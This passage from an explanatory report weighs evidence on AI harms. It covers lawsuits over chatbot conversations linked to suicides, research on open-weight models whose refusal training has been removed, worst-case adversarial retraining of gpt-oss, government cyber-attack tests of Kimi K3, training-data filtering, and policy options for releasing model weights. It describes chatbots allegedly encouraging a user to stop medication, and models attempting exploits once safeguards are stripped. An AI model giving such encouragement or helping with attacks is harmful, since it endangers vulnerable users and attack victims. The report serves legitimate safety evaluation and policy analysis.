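Families could bring more than a thousand well-founded lawsuits in either of the last two scenarios. Deaths that a chatbot prevents don't lead to lawsuits, so court records would look much the same whether it saved lives overall or cost them. Dozens of lawsuits could occur in any of the scenarios, including the first if the plaintiffs are wrong about causation. National death statistics wouldn't show which scenario is true either, since suicide rates can change by more than 2% from one year to the next for unrelated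 reasons.

This argument shows only that counts can't establish a net effect. The effect could still be large, and even a net benefit wouldn't excuse the 1,200 added deaths in the second scenario if a better safeguard could have prevented them.

Counts are also a poor guide to current models. The complaints by Winters, the Raines and Gates all concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Winters and Gates sued the year after the events they describe. If a model released this autumn were just as dangerous, few lawsuits about it would have reached a court yet.

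### What a transcript can show

A full transcript can show who first raised a dangerous idea, whether the chatbot recommended help, and whether the person's plans changed after a particular reply. In the Wan case, the first causal link would be weaker if she told the chatbot she had already decided to stop her medication, and stronger if she asked whether she should stop and the chatbot replied with encouragement and a schedule.

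Transcripts can also show which safeguard failed. If Winters is right that the advice to see a doctor disappeared partway through, OpenAI can find where that happened and test whether newer models do the same, as Moore and colleagues did when they replayed real conversations in *DelusionEval*. A database entry that records only "death linked to chatbot" doesn't show a developer what to fix.

Extracts in a complaint are less useful than the whole record, because lawyers choose the most damaging lines. A chatbot that wrote one terrible reply after recommending a doctor 50 times presents a different problem from one that never mentioned a doctor. The record itself may be incomplete, because users can delete conversations, as the note in the Gates case illustrates. Even a complete transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, or what they heard from friends, read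 elsewhere or kept to themselves.

### A study that could measure the effect

Comparing people who confide in chatbots with people who don't would be misleading. People in crisis have more reason to seek out a chatbot and are also more likely to die, so chatbots would look dangerous even if they had no effect. Researchers could instead compare each person's chatbot use just before a crisis with the same person's use some months earlier. This accounts for stable differences between people, but a worsening illness may still increase both chatbot use and the danger.

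Random assignment would solve this. Researchers can't ethically assign people to receive harmful advice, but developers often release new safeguards gradually, and they could choose at random which users get them first. With users' consent, independent researchers could then link users in both groups to their hospital and death records.

Such a trial would have to be very large because deaths are rare. If 1 in 1,000 users who show signs of suicidal intent died within a year, and a new safeguard prevented a tenth of those deaths, the trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show such signs still held, about 1.8 million people would qualify in a given week, so only the largest developers could run the trial. Emergency visits for self-harm are more common. If 2% of these users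 had one each year, the trial would need only about 73,000 people in each group to detect the same proportional drop.

This trial would measure the effect of adding a safeguard, but not whether people are better off with chatbots at all. To test that, researchers could offer a chatbot to a random half of the people on a therapy waiting list and give everyone the same helpline numbers and emergency contacts. The result would apply to people already seeking care, and might not hold for a teenager who has told nobody about their distress.

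## Open-weight models: tests of what remains after guardrails are removed

People can remove the refusal training from a downloaded model at low cost, and altered copies circulate on public websites. The compliance rate in the harm chain is close to 100% for these copies, as it was for the stripped builds in the terrorism pilot. The harm then depends on how many people misuse the models and how much the models can help them, and refusal tests don't measure either factor.

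### How many altered models exist

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for versions altered to stop them refusing requests. It found 3,471 original altered versions published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. Deleting an original does little to limit access, because its copies remain available under other accounts and on other sites.

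Earlier counts are hard to compare with this one because totals depend on whether researchers count copies, and on search terms that find an altered model only if its name or description indicates the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on the same site, or about 1.7%. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

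The altered models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about 180 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. One person or program can download a model many times, so the total is not a count of people. The ten most popular models had more than 2.5 million downloads each, so a typical altered model had far fewer than the average.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes.

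This doesn't mean that a quarter of requests to altered models are harmful. The applications had an average of about seven "stars", GitHub's mark of approval, so many of them may have few users. Criminals also have little reason to publish their tools. The evidence of harmful use is stronger for images than for text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

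Most of the text models in circulation are probably too weak to help much with the most severe harms. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. To judge the risk of severe harm, researchers need to know what the strongest open models can do when such groups use them.

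### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make the larger one. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a determined attacker wouldn't use the released version unmodified.

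The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained one copy of the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser.

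Refusal rates are a poor guide to capability, as one biology test shows. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but the retrained model beat the expert score of about 20%.

OpenAI compared the retrained models with o3, a closed model that it had already judged below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

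| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Three existing open models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human scores |

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The models' failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints.

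According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. It judged the marginal risk small and released the models.

If anything, the comparison overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to other open models. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other models or give them the same tools, so those models could probably have scored higher. But an attacker with better data or tools might have drawn more harmful capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The tests also involved no novices, and the laboratory trial described earlier found much less uplift than experts had expected from benchmark scores.

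Marginal risk can be a misleading standard when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it. No single release looks important, but ten releases raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its method before the final tests. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight. The main gap was that OpenAI never revealed the scores that would count as High, though it told METR it had set internal thresholds in advance. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to them.

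### Testing since gpt-oss

Scoring below o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but open models have since far surpassed that level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates the overall ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as on a par with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed systems, as High in biology in July 2025. Some open models may therefore have reached the High level, although overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology.

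Few developers have published tests that could settle the question. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful as a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such testing as necessary to assess the worst case.

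In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set four criteria for evaluations that account for the particular risks of open weights, which methods designed for closed models tend to miss. They examined 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

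Casper is an author of both papers, so they aren't entirely independent. A model that meets none of the criteria may still be harmless, for example because it is too weak to help with anything serious, but its developer can't show that without adequate tests.

Some open-model developers now accept that they need a wider margin of safety. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, wrote the November 2026 framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that the capability thresholds for further action before release should be more conservative for open models, because the developer can't add controls later. Government review may not provide that margin either. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excluded open-weight ones.

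### The assessment of Kimi K3

British and American government testers examined one leading open model, Kimi K3, before its planned release for download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages partly for this reason.

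The testers asked Kimi K3 to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) for 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code. They also gave it access to a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
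| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. The single complete attack shows that an open model can complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network without human help once it has initial access. But there were only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it.

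UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Similarly, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Removing these models' guardrails would therefore give an attacker little extra help with these tasks.

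The assessment didn't report retraining Kimi K3 to improve its attacks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so it was a less demanding test. Retraining barely helped gpt-oss in cybersecurity, but it might help a different model more, so the result is better read as a minimum estimate of Kimi K3's attack ability than as a worst case.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and comparing their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short cybersecurity tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months,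 down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The research group Epoch AI reported a gap at the upper end of that range in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months from Artificial Analysis's general benchmark scores. Epoch AI had earlier used its own index of general ability to estimate an average gap of four months since January 2026.

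| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Open models are not always further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in overall ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of about six months, and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, a lag of about four months.

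Timing explains some of the differences. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. If no open model had matched the April models by October, the measured lag would have been at least six months, even if open models had kept improving. This could explain why Epoch AI's estimate is at the top of UK AISI's earlier range, but the two groups also used different tests.

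The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers, so public scores may understate the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's output, could also explain uneven results, but the government assessment didn't test this.

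UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. But the lag doesn't protect against what open models can already do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

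Low prices also make up for some of the difference in ability. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed about half the time. Repeated attempts would work best on software that the attacker can test privately, because repeated failures against a live network would probably alert its defenders.

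### Defences that might survive a download

Developers have tried to make models resist harmful retraining, with little success. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these defences. This is probably because the defensive training hides a model's knowledge without erasing it.

Filtering tries to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this in the joint study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford mentioned earlier. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The filtering had two stages:

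1. A program searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection.
2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. One version skipped the second stage and removed everything the first flagged.

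The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The models' scores stayed low throughout, which is the basis for the tenfold advantage over defences added later. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the other defences but not the filtering. This matters because honest users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

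O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that an attacker who got that far could easily continue. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, since the harmless collection of questions and papers they used cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both retrained and given such passages. The weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who has already found the right passage may not need much help from a model. It would matter more if the hard part were combining many passages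 into a workable plan.

The results may not hold for the largest models. The experimental models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same reduction. OpenAI's reduction may have left enough material for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on how developers filter the data, but developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods.

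Stricter filtering can also discard harmless science. In the later part of the training data, the second stage cleared almost half of the documents that the first had flagged, so a developer who relied on search terms alone would lose a lot of it. The general tests showed no clear damage, but they might miss a loss that would matter to a working biologist.

As with offensive text, filtering training data does little to prevent a general willingness to comply with harmful requests, because that takes no specialist knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it could also make a model worse at finding and fixing flaws. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering can remove what attackers need while keeping what defenders need. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded.

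## The benefits of open models, and how to weigh them against the harm

The features that make an open-weight model easy to misuse also make it useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to a technology company, and a researcher can study its internal workings. Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh such benefits against the harm, but researchers have measured only a few of the benefits.

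### What users save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated the savings from using open models with data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to models from many companies. Closed models handled 80% of the text on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Yet closed models scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

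Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers had used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Moving that work to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, so they scaled up the result and estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other assumptions gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

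That figure is money that customers could have saved but didn't. Nagle and Yue estimated the value of the use that open models actually got by reversing the calculation, as if the users of open models had moved to closed ones. The result was only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

Both estimates compare models only on price and benchmark scores. A company may have good reasons to pay more, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign supplier, so some of the $24.8 billion was probably never available. But the estimates also leave out models that people run on their own machines or fine-tune for their own work, where openness may matter most.

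Customers have since moved towards open models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that they produced 69.1% of the text in a more recent OpenRouter snapshot. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) attributes more than half of all use to Chinese open models, up from about 2% in mid-2025. Open models' share of spending must be smaller than their 69.1% share of text, at about 27% if the sixfold price gap still held. *State of AI* (2026) likewise found that open models on OpenRouter mostly do cheap, high-volume work, while closed models do the more valuable tasks. The realised savings have probably grown a lot since 2025, but a new total can't be calculated from these shares alone.

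OpenRouter's customers are unusual in that they can switch models easily. In broader research that PyTorch summarises, about 63% of companies used open models. Meta, which publishes the open Llama models, commissioned that research.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Automated systems inflate this count by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of customers from a single download adds only one. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads, so a rule that restricted only the largest models would not affect most of them, though it could affect much of the traffic on OpenRouter, where large models are popular.

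### Research that needs the weights

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model as a research tool or studied one. In the first half of 2026, open models appeared in 44.0% of the papers that used a single family of models and 87.2% of those that used several. Researchers don't necessarily choose open models out of a commitment to open science. The recent growth in their use came mainly from Chinese models, while use of Llama and the French Mistral models fell.

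These counts don't show how much of the research required an open model, but some of it plainly did. Researchers needed access to parameters to compare refusal training at each position in a response, estimate very rare failures by importance sampling, and test whether filtered models could relearn dangerous material. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Safety filters can also block legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include abuse.

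Stephen Casper, who has co-written several papers on the risks of open weights, writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it is hard to overstate how much these models help by enabling safety research and spreading power.

Some research questions can't be answered with a model's weights alone. To learn where a model's biases come from, for example, researchers also need its training data, which developers seldom publish. Much safety research also works well on older models, so it benefits less from the next open release than from having open models at all. One exception is the broad misalignment that followed training on insecure code. It barely appeared in weaker models, so researchers who had only those might have missed it.

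### Privacy, languages and power

Open models can protect privacy because a bank or clinic can run one on its own computers, even without an internet connection, so no outside company sees the data. Kapoor and colleagues, Tse and colleagues and a 2024 US government review all list this benefit, but none of them estimates how much it is worth. Privacy also benefits criminals. It helps explain why makers of child sexual abuse images use open models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, which Casper cites.

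Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language or region that large companies neglect, and Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model adapted for Thai. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, up 98% in a year, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The number of projects doesn't show whether Thai speakers get better answers. Local models can also be less safe. Airavata, the Indian model, refused many harmless requests and still complied with many harmful ones.

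The argument about power is partly that a few closed developers currently decide what a model may say, whereas anyone can change an open model's rules. Users can remove a rule on satire or drug advice that they think is wrong, but they can also remove one that blocks help with fraud. The argument is also economic, since companies that build on open models don't have to train their own or accept a single supplier's terms. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this will reduce concentration among the makers of chips and other computing hardware.

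Use of open models has also become concentrated. By Lambert and Brand's count, Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads, and developers built 69% of new adaptations on it in February 2026. If Qwen has a flaw, thousands of products may inherit it, and Alibaba can't install a fix in all of them as the provider of a closed model could.

| Benefit | What researchers have measured | What remains unknown |
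|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | $0.35–1.23 billion realised in 2025, and $24.8 billion missed | Value of local and adapted models |
| Research | Share of papers that use open models | How many of those papers needed the weights |
| Privacy and local use | Nothing beyond the technical fact | Amount of use and its value |
| Neglected languages | Counts of projects and contributors | Whether speakers get better answers |
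| Less concentrated power | Shares of downloads and adaptations | Whether prices or rules became fairer |

It is a mistake to treat the benefits as zero because nobody has measured them, and the same applies to weapon risks that no trial has measured.

### The six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues proposed adapting threat modelling from computer security to measure the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method's six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though their findings weren't necessarily wrong.

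The steps are easiest to follow with one kind of misuse. Applied to phishing, with the experimental results described earlier, they run as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who is behind it and what resources they have. Here it is a small, unskilled fraud group that wants staff at many companies to type their passwords into a fake login page. A spy agency pursuing one executive would need a separate analysis.
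2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already write phishing emails by hand, and some people click on them. A full analysis would also need the money lost, which none of the experiments measured.
3. Describe the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues expected email filters to work whether a person or a model wrote the message. The filter in the university experiment missed almost all the test emails, although harmless test emails may lack warning signs such as a known fraudulent link.
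4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In the same experiment, small open models personalised emails cheaply and got more clicks than generic emails did. But the closed model GPT-4o rarely refused to write such emails either. Compared with closed models, then, the main advantage of an open one is that nobody monitors the account.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. A company can give its staff hardware login keys, which don't work on a fake page however convincing the email was. Defenders can use models to detect fraud too.
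6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that losses rise roughly in line with clicks. It also covers only writing emails, and the risk could be much greater if models held long conversations with victims.

How much harm open models add depends on what they are compared with. Open models as a group probably make phishing somewhat worse than it would be without any AI. A new and more capable open model would add very little to that harm, because small ones that anyone can already download are good enough for phishing.

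The same steps lead to different conclusions for other kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models made such images much easier to produce and defences were poor. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have become much better at cyberattacks since 2024, so that risk needs to be reassessed. The framework also has no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

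### How the US government used marginal risk

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for a review of models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department. It published its report in 2024 and counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
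2. It is greater than for other technology, such as search engines and less capable AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, beyond what models already available for download cause or provide.

The third condition excludes most of the phishing risk, but also most of the benefits discussed above. A clinic that is happy with an existing open model gains little privacy from a new one, and the $24.8 billion in missed savings came from ignoring models that were already available. Advocates who count the full benefits of openness but only the added risk of the next release are therefore making an uneven comparison, as are critics who do the reverse.

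NTIA found that the evidence on future models was weak, because most research covers models already released. Proof that a restriction was needed might therefore come too late to be useful. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous. NTIA also rejected the argument that releasing an unsafe model is acceptable if equally unsafe models already exist.

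### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. Another company will probably publish an equally capable one in a few months anyway. The decision then affects only what happens before that date:

marginal harm = added harm per month × months until an equal open model is available

marginal benefit = added benefit per month × the same months

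"Added" means beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. All amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Model | Added benefit per month | Added harm per month | Months | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine upgrade | 50 | 10 | 4 | +160 |
| Much better at cyberattacks | 50 | 80 | 4 | −120 |
| Much better at cyberattacks, rival close behind | 50 | 80 | 1 | −30 |

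The number of months before a rival publishes something similar multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it changes the size of the net result but not whether it is positive. A developer who argues that a rival will do so next month has shown that the decision to release matters less, but it may still be the wrong decision.

A developer can also delay publication. Suppose the developer of the second model gave it only to security teams for the first two months, and they fixed enough flaws to halve the harm. Publishing it for the remaining two months would bring $100 million in benefit and $80 million in harm. The net gain of $20 million is better than the $120 million loss from publishing at once, and slightly better than the zero from never publishing. The repairs would also reduce the harm from the rival's model when it arrived.

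A small chance of disaster can reverse these results. If the routine upgrade carried a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of enabling a $50 billion attack, its expected harm would rise by $50 million a month, and the net benefit of $160 million would become a net loss of $40 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the net benefit would still be $140 million. None of the uplift trials described earlier could distinguish between those two probabilities.

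### Many small steps

Small increases can add up to a large one, which is a weakness of both the formula above and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" scenario. If twelve developers published models one month apart, and each model added $5 million to the monthly harm, the formula would attribute to each developer only the $5 million added in the month before the next release, for a total of $60 million. The actual harm over the year would be $390 million more than with no releases.

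Defenders of open release can reply that the formula undercounts benefits in the same way. If each model also added $8 million in monthly benefit, the formula would count only $96 million of the actual $624 million, and the year as a whole would still be worthwhile. The objection is stronger when harm grows faster than benefit, for example if the twelfth model can complete a step of weapons work that had stopped everyone using the first eleven.

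Bengio and colleagues add that better defences could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve. This argument holds for phishing, where hardware keys already work. It is less reassuring for biology, because improvements such as stricter screening of DNA orders depend on many companies and governments. Where defences can't keep up, developers also need to check absolute risk, as OpenAI's researchers recommended.

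### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but publishing is permanent, so waiting is valuable when the harm is uncertain. Suppose the benefit is again $50 million a month for four months, and there is an 80% chance that the harm is $10 million a month and a 20% chance that it is $150 million a month.

| Choice | Expected net benefit ($ millions) |
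|---|---|
| Publish now | +48 |
| Test for a month, then publish only if the harm is low | +96 |
| Wait a month, learn nothing, then publish | +36 |
| Publish now and withdraw after a month if the harm is high | +108 |

The last choice is available only for a closed model. With open weights, a month of testing doubles the expected benefit in this example, even though the model is probably fairly safe.

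The best reply to this objection, in the third row, is that delay has drawbacks and helps only if the developer learns something from it. NTIA's point about late evidence suggests that developers sometimes won't. But they can learn a good deal by retraining a model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by first offering it as an online service. OpenAI also released its GPT-2 models in stages between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and found no evidence of misuse during that time.

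Honest users also benefit from the fact that a downloaded model can't be withdrawn. A provider can retire a closed model or raise its price, but a hospital that has downloaded an open model can keep using the version it has tested.

### Different winners and losers

A dollar total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the routine upgrade in the example saves ten million people $20 each and costs 4,000 fraud victims $10,000 each. The net gain is still $160 million, but the victims may have got nothing from the model, and nobody asked them whether the trade was fair.

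Nearly every useful technology harms some people, and a society can compensate them. Victims of crimes committed with open models are harder to compensate than victims of faulty cars, because they usually can't find out which model the criminal used. Some harms shouldn't be traded against savings at all. Few people would accept more child sexual abuse images so that small businesses could pay less for customer service. Such harms should be prevented in the way that burdens everyone else least.

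Restricting models also harms people. Those harmed might include a clinic that can't legally send its records abroad, or speakers of a language that no large company supports, and many of them have little political influence. Unequal harm is therefore a reason to look closely at who is affected, but it doesn't settle the question for either side.

A developer's incentives differ from the public's. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that a developer's short-term gains from openness cover less than half of its short-term costs, so developers must expect later rewards, such as more companies building on their models. Those rewards depend on adoption and not directly on whether the public benefits.

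### Release by default, by tiers or up to a limit

People who favour release by default think governments should let developers publish weights freely, and should monitor what happens. Among official reviews, NTIA's conclusion comes closest to this view. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring openness, and the data company Databricks told NTIA that developers should be free to publish even frontier models. Their case is strongest for ordinary models, whose benefits are immediate and whose risks are mostly familiar. Release by default also avoids giving a few companies or officials the power to decide who may use AI. But monitoring can only inform decisions about later models, because a dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are published. Governments also still have few ways to see how people use downloaded models.

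Özcan and colleagues would instead release models in tiers, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe. Most models could stay fully open. For a model above a set threshold, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, under rules like those for genetic and medical data in the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. In an article for Transformer, the same three researchers argue that tiered release would protect openness, since one serious misuse could turn the public against all open models.

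Tiers would preserve much of the research benefit, but they'd do less for a company that wants cheap software or a developer working on a neglected language. Vetted downloads can also fail. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who had accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked. Sandboxes avoid this problem but need funding. The proposal also depends on agreed standards for safety, which didn't exist when Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025. Without them, one company can withhold a model it considers too dangerous to publish while another lets anyone download an equally capable one.

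A stricter view is that nobody should publish weights above some level of capability, whatever the benefits. Özcan and colleagues accept that this may eventually be the safest course for some models. A firm limit is easiest to defend for biological weapons, where the harm from one successful attack could outweigh years of savings. It is harder to defend for cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open models on their own systems to find flaws and respond to attacks, without relying on a few closed providers. Researchers have complained that those providers' filters sometimes block legitimate security work.

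Any limit needs tests that show which models exceed it, and very few developers of open models have published adequate ones. The limit must also apply in more than one country. If American developers stopped at it and Chinese ones didn't, the rule would delay the harm by a few months and then leave the world using Chinese models. Supporters can answer that even a few months would give defenders time to prepare, and that China also has reasons to fear an engineered pandemic. A Chinese proposal by Tse and colleagues does set stricter thresholds for open models, but they are voluntary.

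### Chinese models and the US Congress

American policy has moved away from the question NTIA asked. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in January 2025, and Congress now worries mainly about who makes the open models that Americans use. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

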